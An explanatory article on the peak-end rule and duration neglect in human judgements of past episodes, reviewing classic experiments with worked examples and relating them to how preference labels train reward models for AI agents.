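# The peak-end rule, duration neglect and recency: how people judge past episodes and clips of agent behaviour

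## Judging an episode after it has ended

The peak-end rule is a claim from psychology that people judge a past experience by roughly the average of its most intense moment and its last one. Duration neglect is the related claim that the length of the experience has little effect on that judgement. Psychologists developed both ideas in the early 1990s, largely with pain and short films in mind. The ideas are now also relevant to training robots and other AI agents. Engineers often show people two short clips of an agent's behaviour and ask which is better, and the usual method of learning from the answers treats every moment of a clip as equally important.

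Suppose a patient rates her discomfort every five minutes during a twenty-minute visit to the dentist, on a scale from 0 (none) to 10 (unbearable). She gives a 1 while she settles into the chair, a 3 for the injection, a 6 for the drilling and a 2 for the polishing. That evening a friend asks how bad the visit was on the same scale, and she answers with one number. The four numbers from the chair are *moment ratings*, which record how good or bad an episode is as it happens. The evening's number is a *retrospective evaluation*, one overall judgement of an episode, given after it has ended.

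People give the second kind of answer almost as confidently as the first. Kahneman et al. (1993), in *When More Pain is Preferred to Less*, doubt that this confidence is deserved, because to answer in the evening the patient has to remember the visit and then evaluate what she remembers, and she can get either step wrong. The rules below concern the second step. They require only that her answer comes out as if she had done arithmetic on four stored numbers, whether or not she actually does it.

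It matters which rule fits, because people use their memories to decide what to repeat and what to avoid. In *Back to Bentham?*, Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) call what a moment rating measures "instant utility" and what a retrospective evaluation measures "remembered utility". They illustrate the gap between the two with an imaginary patient who has profound amnesia and two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock. Each morning he has forgotten the shock, so he has no preference between the toasters, and an observer can't tell from his choices which one hurts him.

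### Four rules for turning moments into a verdict

Write the moment ratings in order as $r_1, r_2, \dots, r_n$. The simplest rule adds them up:

$$\text{Sum} = r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_n$$

For the dentist example, this gives 1 + 3 + 6 + 2 = 12. Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993), in *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, give a compelling argument for adding, based on a course of painful daily injections. Anyone who agrees that nine injections are worse than seven by exactly the pain of the eighth and ninth has accepted that suffering can be added up.

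The second rule divides by the number of moments:

$$\text{Mean} = \frac{r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_n}{n}$$

The dentist visit scores 3. Every moment still counts equally, but a long visit no longer scores worse just because it is long.

The third is the peak-end average. The *peak* is the most intense moment of an episode, good or bad, and the *end* is its last moment or last short stretch:

$$\text{Peak-end} = \frac{r_{\text{peak}} + r_{\text{end}}}{2}$$

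In this example, the average of the peak and the end is (6 + 2) / 2 = 4. The *peak-end rule* is the claim that a retrospective evaluation is close to this average. The chair and the injection do not affect it.

The fourth rule keeps every moment but shrinks the older ones, by a factor $\gamma$ (gamma) between 0 and 1 for each step back from the end:

$$\text{Discounted sum} = \gamma^{\,n-1} r_1 + \gamma^{\,n-2} r_2 + \dots + \gamma\, r_{n-1} + r_n$$

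With $\gamma = 0.9$ the four dentist ratings get weights of about 0.73, 0.81, 0.9 and 1, and the result is about 10.6. Setting $\gamma$ to 1 brings back the plain sum, and as $\gamma$ approaches 0 only the last moment survives. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, a set of benchmark tasks for agents that learn from simulated human judges, use this rule to imitate a "myopic" judge who mostly remembers how a clip finished. (Readers who know reinforcement learning should note the direction. Discounting there usually shrinks *later* rewards, and this formula shrinks earlier ones.)

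The discounted sum is a *recency* rule, which gives later moments more weight than earlier ones, whatever their intensity. The peak-end rule also favours the ending, but it gives the peak the same weight wherever it falls in the episode, whereas a pure recency rule would give an early peak less weight than a late one.

The four results are on different scales, so there is no point in comparing 12 with 4. It is more useful to change the episode and see which way each result moves.

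| Moment ratings | Sum | Mean | Peak-end | Discounted sum (γ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 6, 2 (the visit) | 12 | 3 | 4 | 10.6 |
| 1, 1, 3, 3, 6, 6, 2, 2 (everything takes twice as long) | 24 | 3 | 4 | 17.8 |
| 1, 2, 3, 6 (same moments, worst one last) | 12 | 3 | 6 | 11.0 |
| 1, 3, 6, 2, 1 (five more minutes of mild discomfort) | 13 | 2.6 | 3.5 | 10.5 |
| 1, 3, 6, 2, 0 (five more minutes of nothing) | 12 | 2.4 | 3 | 9.5 |

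Doubling the length doubles the sum but leaves the mean and the peak-end average unchanged. A patient who judges by either of those two shows *duration neglect*, which Fredrickson and Kahneman define as an episode's length having little or no *independent* effect on its retrospective evaluation. This means that length adds next to nothing once the moment ratings are accounted for. A longer unpleasant procedure may still be judged worse because it hurts more as it goes on, but the moment ratings capture that effect.

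They connect this to the novelist Milan Kundera's idea that memory makes photographs, not films. Someone replaying a film can weigh each incident by how long it lasted, but photographs have no running time, so the natural way to combine them is to average them. The weights in any average add up to one however long the episode was, so its length does not affect the result. The peak-end rule is the extreme case, in which only two photographs are kept.

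### Temporal monotonicity

*Temporal monotonicity* is the principle that adding a bad moment to an episode makes it worse and adding a good one makes it better. For example, five more minutes of mild discomfort should make a dental visit worse. Fredrickson and Kahneman treat this principle as a logical rule.

Only the sum always satisfies it. In the table's fourth row, the patient suffers everything she did before plus a little extra, yet three of the four rules score the visit as *less* bad. The mean drops whenever the added moment is milder than the average so far. The peak-end average drops whenever the added moment is milder than the old ending. The discounted sum can also drop, though less easily. Each new moment reduces the weight of all the earlier ones by a tenth, so the total falls if the new rating is less than a tenth of the running total. Here that threshold is about 1.06, so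 a rating of 1 is just low enough.

Adding five minutes of neutral feeling should leave an episode's score unchanged, and in the table's last row only the sum meets this requirement. Kahneman and colleagues make the requirement the first of three axioms for total utility, meaning how good or bad an episode really was for the person who lived through it. The second says that improving any moment never makes the total worse. The third says that replacing one part of an episode with a better part improves the whole, whatever comes before or after. They prove that a measure satisfies all three axioms if and only if it ranks episodes by adding up their moment-by-moment ratings over time, possibly after rescaling the ratings in a way that keeps their order and leaves zero at zero. The order in which the moments occur therefore doesn't matter. In the table's third row, the sum and the mean stay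 the same when the moments are reordered, while the other two measures change.

The third axiom is the most open to dispute, because whether a strenuous walk or a book makes the better afternoon surely depends on whether the person spent the morning playing tennis or working at a computer. Kahneman and colleagues raise this case themselves, and answer that the tiredness from tennis should already show up in the moment ratings of the walk. That works if a rating on a ten-point scale reflects everything relevant about what came before and what the person expects next, which is doubtful.

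So there is a decent case that people *should* judge an episode by the sum, but the experiments suggest that they rely more on the peak and the end.

### How preference labels train a reward model

In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number attached to each step of its behaviour, and somebody has to supply those numbers. This is easy for a board game, but nobody knows how to write a formula that rewards a robot for scrambling an egg well.

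Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, get the numbers from people's choices instead. The system takes short *segments* of the agent's behaviour, which people usually see as video clips (in this paper, one to two seconds long). A person watches two segments and says which is better, or that they are equally good. This answer is a *preference label*. If the person says she can't compare them, the system drops the pair from the data. A neural network, the reward model, then learns to give each step a reward that would explain the labels, and the agent trains on those rewards. The process repeats as the agent's new behaviour supplies new pairs to compare.

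The link between rewards and labels has two parts, which are worth keeping apart. One is a score for each segment. The usual choice is the *partial return*, the plain sum of the rewards at every step of the segment:

$$R(\sigma) = \sum_{t} \hat r(s_t, a_t)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the segment, $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the situation and the agent's action at step $t$, and $\hat r$ is the reward model's current estimate. The other part is the *Bradley-Terry model*, a formula that turns the difference between two scores into the probability of preferring one option:

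$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B))}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half, a one-point lead gives 0.73, and a three-point lead gives 0.95. Christiano and colleagues note that chess ratings work on the same principle, with the gap between two players' Elo points predicting how often the stronger one wins.

Training adjusts the network's rewards to make the observed labels as probable as possible. It does this by reducing a penalty called cross-entropy loss, which for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the person's choice. The penalty is 0.31 if that probability was 0.73, and 1.31 if it was 0.27.

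Bradley-Terry does not require the score to be a sum. The *B-Pref* benchmark uses the discounted sum, but the peak-end average would fit the same formula just as easily. Using the sum is an additional assumption about people. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, found this assumption in nearly all the recent work they surveyed. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) still presents summed rewards inside Bradley-Terry as the standard framework. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, also attribute the partial-return assumption to most of the literature, although they depart from it themselves.

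### Where the assumption and the psychology part ways

In *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, Bewley and Lecue (2021) explain that using the sum assumes the person watching assesses each step of the clip on its own and adds up the results accurately, giving every step equal weight. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge part of this in a footnote, saying that their formula could be read as treating people as indifferent to *when* things happen in a clip. These assumptions are close to the conditions that Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin set out for a correct total. Their theory treats the sum as a standard that human judgement often fails to meet, whereas reward learning uses it to describe human judgement.

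Suppose higher numbers are now better, and a labeller's moment-by-moment opinion runs 1, 3, 6, 2 for segment A and 3, 4, 3, 3 for segment B. The partial returns are 12 and 13, so the standard model predicts that she will choose B 73% of the time. If she instead judges by the average of peak and end, the scores are 4 and 3.5, and the same Bradley-Terry formula predicts that she will choose A 62% of the time. The reward model can only fit such labels by giving A's steps a larger total than B's, even though their total is smaller by her own moment-by-moment opinion. The agent will therefore tend to get more reward for whatever happened at A's peak or end than her opinion at the time would justify.

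Clip length hardly matters here, because Knox and colleagues assume that the two segments in a pair are equally long, and for equal lengths the sum and the mean of the rewards always pick the same winner. The duration of events within a clip still matters. If a robot arm shakes for ten steps out of twenty, the partial return includes all ten steps of shaking. A peak-end judge counts only the worst shake, and counts it a second time if the clip ends on it.

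How far a labeller's judgement departs from the sum may depend on how she sees the clips. Bewley and Lecue expect the peak-end rule to apply to video, which unfolds in time, in contrast to static displays such as line plots. They placed two looping videos side by side and set no time limit, hoping to weaken the effect. They also worry that people judge a clip partly by what they expect the agent to do next. A labeller might then have a sensible reason to weight the ending, because it shows the state the agent has reached and therefore indicates its *end-state value*, the reward the agent can still expect from that state.

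They say they keep the sum anyway because it is simple and the mathematics depends on it. A standard learning algorithm maximises a total of per-step rewards, so it can directly use a verdict that splits into per-step rewards. A peak-end verdict doesn't split that way, because a step's value depends on whether the clip contains a more intense step and on whether the clip ends on that step.

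## Film clips and written discomfort records

*Experiences Extended Across Time* (Varey and Kahneman, 1992) first showed duration neglect, in people who judged someone else's discomfort from a written record alone. Liersch and McKenzie (2009) later reran the task with almost the same instructions in *Duration neglect by numbers*. Participants read about students who had spent some time in an unpleasant state, such as sitting in a vibrating room, listening to loud drilling or standing in an awkward position. Every five minutes, each student had supposedly rated their discomfort at that moment from 0 (none) to 10 (almost unbearable), and the record was just a list of these ratings. Participants gave each record a single rating from 0 (not bad at all) to 100 (extremely bad).

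The main set had 24 records. In each, discomfort rose or fell over 15, 25 or 35 minutes, within one of four ranges (2 to 6, 2 to 8, 4 to 6 or 4 to 8). The same participant therefore judged both 2-5-8 and 2-3-4-5-6-7-8, which starts and ends at the same levels but lasts more than twice as long.

Fredrickson and Kahneman report a reanalysis of the results. The peak and the end, weighted equally, accounted for 94% of the variance in the ratings, and duration accounted for a further 3%. The effect of duration was statistically significant, but it is tiny for records that differed in length by a factor of more than two. (The reanalysis used the published data, so the 94% probably refers to the average rating of each record. Individual participants would have been less predictable.)

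### Why 2-5-8-4 seemed less bad than 2-5-8

A few extra records broke the steady pattern. One was 2-5-8-4, which is 2-5-8 followed by five more minutes at a discomfort of 4. Participants reliably rated it as *less* bad than 2-5-8.

| Record | Sum | Mean | Peak-end average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-5-8 | 15 | 5 | 8 |
| 2-5-8-4 | 19 | 4.75 | 6 |
| 8-5-2 | 15 | 5 | 5 |
| 2-3-4-5-6-7-8 | 35 | 5 | 8 |

Both records peak at 8, but the extra five minutes lower the final rating from 8 to 4, so the peak-end average drops from 8 to 6 even though the sum rises from 15 to 19. Participants judged the longer record less unpleasant, as the peak-end rule predicts. This violates temporal monotonicity, the principle that adding discomfort should make an episode worse.

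However, the mean also drops slightly. Records like 2-5-8 and 8-5-2 are stronger evidence against a plain mean. They contain the same numbers in the opposite order, so their sums and means are identical and only their peak-end averages differ. Participants were highly sensitive to whether discomfort was rising or falling.

Even that doesn't show that participants used the peak-end rule, because all 24 records in the main set changed in equal steps. When a record falls in equal steps, the average of its first number (the peak) and its last equals the mean of the whole record. When it rises in equal steps, the peak and the end are the same number, which is above the mean by half the total rise. A participant who averaged every number and added half the total rise when discomfort increased would therefore give all 24 records the same scores as someone using the peak-end rule, so the 94% is equally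 good evidence for both methods.

Ariely and Loewenstein (2000), in *When Does Duration Matter in Judgment and Decision Making?*, offer a different rival explanation. Their hypothetical judge adds up all the discomfort and then adds the last change in level. This gives 15 + 3 = 18 for 2-5-8 and 19 − 4 = 15 for 2-5-8-4, so the judge prefers the longer record despite counting every minute in full. Kahneman accepts the point in *Joint Comment on "When Does Duration Matter in Judgment and Decision Making?"* (Ariely, Kahneman and Loewenstein, 2000), where the three agree that such reversals do not by themselves demonstrate duration neglect.

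But the same judge's ratings would match the real participants' ratings poorly on the rest of the set. She would give 36 to 2-3-4-5-6-7-8, twice her score for 2-5-8, whereas length made very little difference to the participants' ratings. The reversal is therefore weaker evidence for duration neglect than the small effect of length across the 24 records.

People don't always judge an episode as better when discomfort is added to it. In *Back to Bentham?*, Kahneman and colleagues describe unpublished experiments in which participants choosing between a long and a short written profile almost always avoided the one with the extra discomfort. Most participants made that mistake only when they judged the profiles one by one.

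### Short and long versions of the same film

Fredrickson and Kahneman wanted to know whether people also neglect duration when judging their own experiences. They needed episodes they could shorten without changing anything else. Cutting a film scene short usually removes part of the story, so they chose clips with no plot. The pleasant ones included penguins diving off a glacier, waves breaking on a beach and a puppy playing with a flower. The aversive ones included an amputation and victims of the Holocaust. Ten pilot viewers rated 20 candidates moment by moment, and the researchers kept six pleasant and six aversive clips whose ratings stayed fairly level.

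The short version of each clip was roughly its first third. On average, the pleasant clips lasted 37 seconds in the short version and 111 in the long one, and the aversive clips lasted 29 and 84 seconds. Thirty-two students each watched all twelve clips, six in the short version and six in the long.

While watching, the students moved a sliding knob that controlled a row of 15 lights. Seven green lights stood for degrees of good feeling, seven red ones for degrees of bad feeling, and a yellow one in the middle for neutral. A computer recorded the knob's position every second. The researchers took the most extreme reading as the peak and the average of the last ten seconds as the end. After each clip, the students marked a 100-millimetre line to show how much pleasure or displeasure the film had given them overall.

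Tripling the length of the pleasant films moved the average mark from 50 to 53 millimetres, a difference small enough to be chance. For the aversive films the mark moved from 55 to 65, a reliable difference. That increase may not be an effect of duration itself, because the aversive films also felt worse the longer they ran. The average reading at the end was −3.0 for the short versions and −4.0 for the long ones, on a scale from −7 to 7, and all six films showed the same drift. To check whether the images themselves were getting nastier, the researchers showed the long versions to 20 more people. In 72% of their answers about the aversive films, these viewers said their feelings had got worse, and in 83% they said the basic content had not changed.

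The researchers tested whether length mattered apart from this drift by calculating correlations separately for each viewer, across the six films of each kind, and averaging them. A correlation of 1 would mean that a measure tracks the overall marks perfectly, and 0 that it doesn't track them at all.

| Correlation with the overall evaluation | Pleasant films | Aversive films |
|---|---|---|
| Peak | .77 | .76 |
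| End | .70 | .66 |
| Peak plus end | .78 | .69 |
| Duration | .13 | .25 |
| Peak, holding the end constant | .44 | .28 |
| End, holding the peak constant | .25 | .04 |
| Duration, holding peak plus end constant | .06 | −.02 |

The last line tests duration neglect, and the result is very close to zero, as duration neglect predicts. The evidence for the peak-end rule is weaker. With the pleasant films, the peak and the end each helped to predict the evaluation. With the aversive films, the end added essentially nothing once the peak was known, and the peak alone predicted the evaluation better than the two together. When Kahneman et al. summarised the study later that year, they wrote that a weighted average of the peak and the final rating predicted the evaluations well. For the aversive films, nearly all of the weight would have to be on the peak.

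Fredrickson and Kahneman are rightly cautious about the near-zero figures. Six films are very few for a correlation, although averaging over the viewers helps. A longer film also gives a viewer more chances to reach an extreme reading, so holding the peak constant removes some of the effect of length. They put more trust in the finding that, for the aversive films, duration had a correlation of .41 with the peak and .32 with the end, but only about .25 with the overall evaluation. If viewers had been adding up their displeasure, tripling the length should have affected the total much more than it affected any single moment.

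This argument may be weak because the line was only 100 millimetres long, so a viewer who would put the short version at 55 could not mark the long one three times higher.

Two of the pleasant films produced a pattern similar to the 2-5-8-4 record, but with real experiences. Viewers' average feelings about the waves stayed positive throughout but faded, and the long version got an overall mark of 45 against 51 for the short one. The long puppy film also scored lower than the short one (30 against 34), though the average reading had dipped just below zero by its last seconds. Only 16 people saw each version, so these differences could easily be noise.

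### The same films without the slider

Adjusting a knob throughout every film could teach people to think in terms of moments, so in a second study 96 new students watched the same tapes without one. Afterwards they ranked eight pleasant and eight aversive clips (the twelve test clips plus four others) to help the researchers put together tapes for future viewers. They were told to make the pleasant tape as pleasant as possible for most people and to minimize the unpleasantness of the other. Half knew about the ranking before watching, while the rest found out at the end and had to rely on memory.

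Among the students who knew in advance, duration correlated .24 with the rankings of the aversive films, about the same as in the first study. Among those who ranked from memory, the correlation was .12, but the difference was only marginally significant. For the pleasant films, the correlations were .06 and .11.

A ranking also avoids the problem of the 100-millimetre line. Each student ranked three long and three short aversive test clips. The long clips were so much longer that anyone ranking by total displeasure should have put all three above the short ones, leaving the two groups at least three places apart on average. The actual gap was one place for the students who knew in advance and half a place for those who ranked from memory. This seems like the best evidence in either study that people were not adding up their displeasure over time. Both gaps were statistically significant,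 though, so Kahneman and colleagues overstate the result when they write that duration left the rankings entirely unaffected.

Without the knob there were no moment-by-moment ratings, so this check supports duration neglect but doesn't test the peak-end rule. It also doesn't show that continuous rating generally leaves overall judgements unchanged. In *Combining Experiences Over Time*, Ariely (1998) applied painful pressure to people's fingers and found that reporting the pain as it happened changed how they judged it overall.

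Ariely, Loewenstein and Kahneman disagree in their joint comment about what the ranking task measured. Ariely and Loewenstein suspect that the students ignored length on purpose, because they assumed the researchers would decide how long each clip should run on the final tape. Kahneman calls this reading strained. The instructions referred to the clips the students had just seen, and none of the students knew that other versions existed.

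Kahneman seems right about the instructions, but the worry is harder to dismiss for the ratings in the first study. Ariely and Loewenstein give the example of a colleague who asks how you would rate your trip to the Grand Canyon overall. You would mislead her if you gave a higher rating just because you had stayed for two weeks. Some viewers may likewise have heard "how much pleasure did you experience?" as "how pleasant was it?", to which length is irrelevant. Ariely and colleagues all accept that some people in these studies may have understood the task this way, but they disagree about how much of the duration neglect this explains.

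### Snapshots and averages

Fredrickson and Kahneman explain these results using Kundera's comparison of memories to photographs. When asked how an episode was, people recall its most striking moments and the feelings attached to them, then average those feelings into one. Kahneman and colleagues later called the result a "representative moment" and compared it to a collage. It stands in for the whole episode but doesn't have to match any moment the person lived through.

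On this account, people know how long the episode lasted but don't think to use the information. The viewers in the first study could clearly tell the long clips from the short ones, though they estimated that the long clips had lasted about twice as long, when the true ratio was three. The account also gives a reason to expect duration to matter less when people judge from memory. Someone watching a long, horrible film gets worn down and impatient for it to finish, and that impatience is probably harder to recall later than the images. The drop from .24 to .12 weakly supports this idea.

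An earlier experiment by Fredrickson suggests that the ending influences how people judge an episode not just because it is the most recent thing in memory. Pairs of strangers talked for several hours. Some believed that they would not continue on another day, and their overall view of the relationship closely matched how they had felt during the last conversation. Those who expected to continue on another day showed no such match. The last conversation was equally recent for everyone, so the difference came from whether it felt like an ending.

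Students who ranked the pleasant films from memory put them in a rather different order from the one the first study's evaluations gave, with the puppy higher and the waves lower. Fredrickson and Kahneman suggest that these students were partly judging the *idea* of each film, and a puppy with a flower is a very appealing idea. If so, at least some of the snapshots came from the written description on the ranking sheet rather than from a moment in the film.

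### Do people really pick out the peak and the end?

The snapshot account is about memory, so it fits the written records poorly, because participants could see every number. Liersch and McKenzie think the layout was partly responsible. The highest and last numbers in a list are easy to spot, and averaging a list feels more natural than adding it up. A bar chart of the same ratings makes the total easy to see, because the total is the shaded area.

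The researchers gave 113 students either lists or bar charts. Each chart had ten slots, with the unused ones left empty, which might have drawn attention to length, so a third group got lists with ten slots as a control. Across three experiments, they found that graphs can make duration neglect disappear without making people pay more attention to duration. They conclude that people who don't have to remember an experience will use all of its moments, and that the format affects how they combine those moments. This is a serious problem for treating the 94% as a fact about how people evaluate experiences in general. It is less of a problem for the film results, since no viewer saw her own ratings in a list.

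The films have a different weakness. The researchers deliberately chose clips that stayed level, so the most intense moment, the last moment and the average moment were all much alike. For the aversive films, the correlation between peak and end was .91. Fredrickson and Kahneman also calculated each viewer's mean reading over the whole film, but dropped it because it added no information beyond the peak and the end. They took this as a reason to prefer the peak and the end, but it supports the mean equally well, because a viewer who averaged every second would have produced much the same results. The problem extends beyond this study. The 2022 meta-analysis *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* found that the peak-end effect was comparable to the effect of the overall average.

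Duration neglect may also be easiest to find in clips that stay level throughout. When Ariely applied heat to people's forearms at a constant temperature, how long it lasted had little effect on their ratings. Duration did affect the ratings when the temperature changed, but they depended mainly on the final intensity and the trend over the second half.

To test whether the ending itself matters, an experimenter has to change only the ending. Kahneman, Fredrickson and two colleagues did this next by giving people a direct choice between two painful trials.

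## The cold-water experiment

Kahneman et al. paid 32 male students at the University of California $10 each for an hour that included two painful trials. In the short trial, a student kept one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In the long trial, he did the same with the other hand, then left it in for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to about 15 °C. The long trial therefore contained all the pain of the short one plus an extra half minute that was milder but still unpleasant for most students.

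The students didn't know that the trials would differ. The experimenter told them that the study compared discomfort in the two hands and that they would do three immersions. Hidden pumps changed the temperature with no audible switch. The researchers varied which trial came first and which hand went with it. During each immersion, the student used a control to light up between 0 and 14 red lights to show his discomfort at that moment. After each trial, he spent seven minutes on a personality questionnaire.

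After two immersions, the experimenter told each student that he could choose which one to repeat in a third. A questionnaire asked which he would pick if he were paid to come back tomorrow, and then which he wanted for the third trial that day. The researchers replaced two students who gave inconsistent answers. After choosing, each student compared the two trials for overall discomfort, length, coldness and difficulty. The students learned only at the very end that there was no third immersion, so they chose believing they would have to go through with it.

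### How many chose the longer trial

The first minute felt much the same in both trials. At 60 seconds, average discomfort was 8.44 in the short trial and 8.34 in the long one, where it then fell by an average of 2.65 over the next 30 seconds. If discomfort peaked at around 60 seconds, the peak-end average is about 8.4 for the short trial and 7.0 for the long one, so the peak-end rule predicts a preference for the long trial. But the long trial involved more total discomfort, so someone who judged by the total would always choose the short one.

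Twenty-two of the 32 students (69%) chose the long trial. Neither the order of the trials nor the choice of hand made a difference. More was at stake in this violation of temporal monotonicity than in rating somebody else's 2-5-8-4 record, because the students were choosing extra pain for themselves.

The researchers then ran the experiment again with 37 participants and no live ratings, in case the lights had drawn attention to the worst and last moments. Twenty-four participants (65%) chose the long trial.

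Kahneman et al. call the first result significant, with a *z* of 2.15 on a sign test. That test uses an approximation, and for samples this small it is easy to calculate the exact probability instead. If every student had chosen by tossing a coin, the chance of a split at least as lopsided as 22 to 10, in either direction, would be

$$p = 2 \sum_{k=22}^{32} \binom{32}{k} \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{32} \approx 0.0501$$

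The same calculation for the other groups gives:

| Group | Chose long | Chose short | Exact two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| All students, first experiment | 22 | 10 | 0.050 |
| Discomfort fell by 2 points or more | 17 | 4 | 0.007 |
| Discomfort fell by 1 point or less | 5 | 6 | 1.0 |
| Replication without live ratings | 24 | 13 | 0.099 |
| Both experiments together | 46 | 23 | 0.008 |

The first experiment's p-value is almost exactly 0.05, the conventional threshold, and the replication's is above it. The researchers had predicted the direction of the effect, so a one-sided test is defensible, and it gives p-values of 0.025 and 0.049. Neither experiment is very convincing alone, but together they are decent evidence that more people prefer the long trial than the short one.

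Comparing the result with a coin toss also understates how far the students' choices were from minimising pain. As Kahneman et al. point out, nobody would have chosen the long trial if everyone had been trying to minimise pain, yet 22 of 32 did. The coin-toss comparison still matters because the students might have been unable to tell the trials apart and picked at random.

The share of participants who chose to repeat the long trial is often given as 80%, which is too high. Across both experiments, it was two thirds. The 80% figure probably comes from the 21 students whose discomfort clearly eased at the end of the long trial, 17 of whom (81%) chose to repeat it. Armitage (2025), in *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule*, sensibly refers only to a significant majority.

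The other 11 students felt little or no easing, and two of them reported more discomfort as the water warmed. Six chose the short trial and five chose the long one. Kahneman et al. count this as a success for the peak-end rule, since a student whose discomfort stays level has about the same peak and end in both trials and should be indifferent. This reading is fair, but the groups are small. Fisher's exact test, which calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap this large between two groups, gives a p-value of 0.056 for 17 of 21 against 5 of 11.

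### Why this is neglect and not ignorance

The comparisons the students made after choosing suggest that they had noticed that one trial was longer. On a scale from −5 to +5, where positive numbers meant that the long trial had lasted longer, the average answer was 1.09, which is reliably above zero. Yet the students' choices had a correlation of only .16 with their judgements of duration, compared with .80 with their judgements of which trial had caused more discomfort.

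There was little sign that students who knew which trial was longer chose differently from those who didn't, which suggests that ignorance doesn't explain their choices. Kahneman et al. conclude that the students had the information but didn't use it. One student apparently noticed this himself after comparing the durations, and muttered, "The choice I made doesn't seem to make much sense."

The average doesn't show how many students were confused, though. Six said the long trial was the shorter one and nine saw no difference. Kahneman et al. write that "most" subjects could retrieve the relative durations, but the 17 of 32 who got it right are barely a majority. The correlation of .16 between knowing the durations and choosing is also imprecise with only 32 people, so the true link could be moderate. The evidence favours duration neglect, but some students may well not have known which trial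 was longer.

Other answers were more clearly wrong. On average, the students said that the long trial caused less discomfort overall and was easier to cope with. They also tended to say that it was less cold at its most extreme moment, although both trials were equally cold at their coldest. They seem to have formed a general impression that the long trial was milder and based several answers on it. This impression had little effect on their judgements of duration, which had a correlation of only .08 with their ratings of discomfort. However, the researchers suspect that some of the six students who called the long trial shorter were influenced by having liked it better.

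### The same test with unpleasant sounds

Charles Schreiber, who co-wrote the cold-water study, later tested the idea with noise. *Determinants of the Remembered Utility of Aversive Sounds* (Schreiber and Kahneman, 2000) included pairs of sounds that were identical except that one continued with an extra stretch of milder but still unpleasant noise. Ariely and Loewenstein report that most listeners chose the longer sound in several of these pairs, so the violation of temporal monotonicity is not limited to cold water.

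But listeners also rated longer sounds as worse than shorter ones, and the difference remained after Schreiber and Kahneman accounted for the loudest and final moments. They describe the effect of duration as additive, meaning that extra time made a sound worse by about the same amount however unpleasant the sound was.

Suppose ten more seconds of a loud noise raise its annoyance rating from 60 to 65. If the effect is additive, ten more seconds of a faint noise also raise its rating by 5, say from 20 to 25. But a listener who added up her annoyance over time would mind the extra loud seconds far more than the extra faint ones. Ariely and Loewenstein give a similar example, in which people ought to care much more about how long a 110-volt electric shock lasts than about how long a 10-volt one does.

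An additive effect of duration can explain why listeners who disliked length still chose the longer sound. The extra time worsens their judgement of the sound by a fixed amount, and the milder ending can improve it by more. Because duration had an effect, "duration neglect" is too strong a name for the result with the sounds. Schreiber and Kahneman suggest that their listeners noticed duration because they had heard many sounds of different lengths, whereas the students in the cold-water study had only two trials to compare.

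### Does the weight of duration depend on the question?

Ariely and Loewenstein base their objection on this sort of variation. They doubt that asking whether people neglect duration is useful, because they expect the answer to depend on the task and on what people are comparing.

They think that a *rating* often ought to leave duration out, whether people keep it for their own use or give it to others. Someone who remembers how unpleasant a dentist's drill feels can decide for herself whether to accept ten minutes of it or two hours. If her memory also reflected the length of the last visit, she would have to correct for that before she could judge the next one. But the length does matter when she makes the *decision*.

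The other part of the objection is that duration is hard to judge in isolation. Ariely and Loewenstein compare it to programming experience in a study by the psychologist Christopher Hsee, who asked people what salary they would offer two job candidates. One had better grades and the other had more experience with a programming language. People who saw both candidates offered more to the experienced one, but when each person saw only one candidate, the one with better grades got higher offers, because people didn't know how much programming experience was a lot. Fifteen seconds of noise may likewise seem long only next to ten. People also tend to judge things against others of the same kind, so a commuter compares this morning's drive with other commutes, not with a drive across the country. If a listener compares long sounds only with other long sounds, her ratings won't reflect duration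 even if she cares about it.

To test this, Ariely and Loewenstein ran four experiments with the same 27 sounds, all resembling a high-pitched scream. Each lasted 10, 15 or 22.5 seconds. Some stayed at one of five levels of loudness, while others rose, fell, or did both. Each experiment set a different task:

- One group rated how annoying each sound was overall, from 0 to 100.
- Another named the lowest payment they would accept to hear the sound again.
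- A third rated each sound against a standard one, which they had heard eight times beforehand. It lasted 15 seconds at medium loudness.
- The last group chose whether they would rather hear the new sound or the standard one again.

The researchers then estimated how much the peak, end and duration each contributed to the answers. In the table, a weight of .3 means when a feature rises by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation across the sounds), the answer rises by .3 of a standard deviation.

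| Task | Peak | End | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate ratings | .437 | .394 | .122 |
| Payment | .416 | .206 | .334 |
| Rating against a standard | .494 | .299 | .266 |
| Choice against a standard | .357 | .345 | .304 |

With separate ratings, which most earlier studies had used, duration had less than a third of the weight of the peak or the end. Its weight more than doubled in each of the other tasks, and people setting a price cared more about how long a sound lasted than about how it ended. These comparisons depend on the sounds the researchers picked, and a wider range of loudness would have made the peak look more important. But every experiment used the same sounds, so the choice of sounds doesn't explain why duration mattered so much less with separate ratings. Differences between the participants probably don't explain it either, because students at Duke University did both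 the first task, separate ratings, and the last, where duration had far more weight. Students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did the other two.

In a different setting, Ariely and Loewenstein asked 30 participants whether they would have answered differently if the question had said "total" instead of "overall", and 28 said no. This result fits the explanation about ratings less neatly. The researchers argue that the total of an unpleasant feeling is alien to most people, like the total windiness of a morning. If so, better wording won't remove the ambiguity, and it is hard to tell from ratings alone whether people care about duration.

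In a joint comment with Ariely and colleagues, Kahneman mainly objects that the design practically guarantees an effect of duration. Anyone who hears 27 sounds in three different lengths will notice length and may guess that the experimenter is interested in it. In ordinary life, he says, people mostly judge one event at a time. His objection is a good reason not to treat .334 as the normal weight of duration, but it can't explain the difference between the four groups, because they all heard the same mixture of lengths. The people naming a price also judged the sounds one at a time.

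### What the choice in cold water adds

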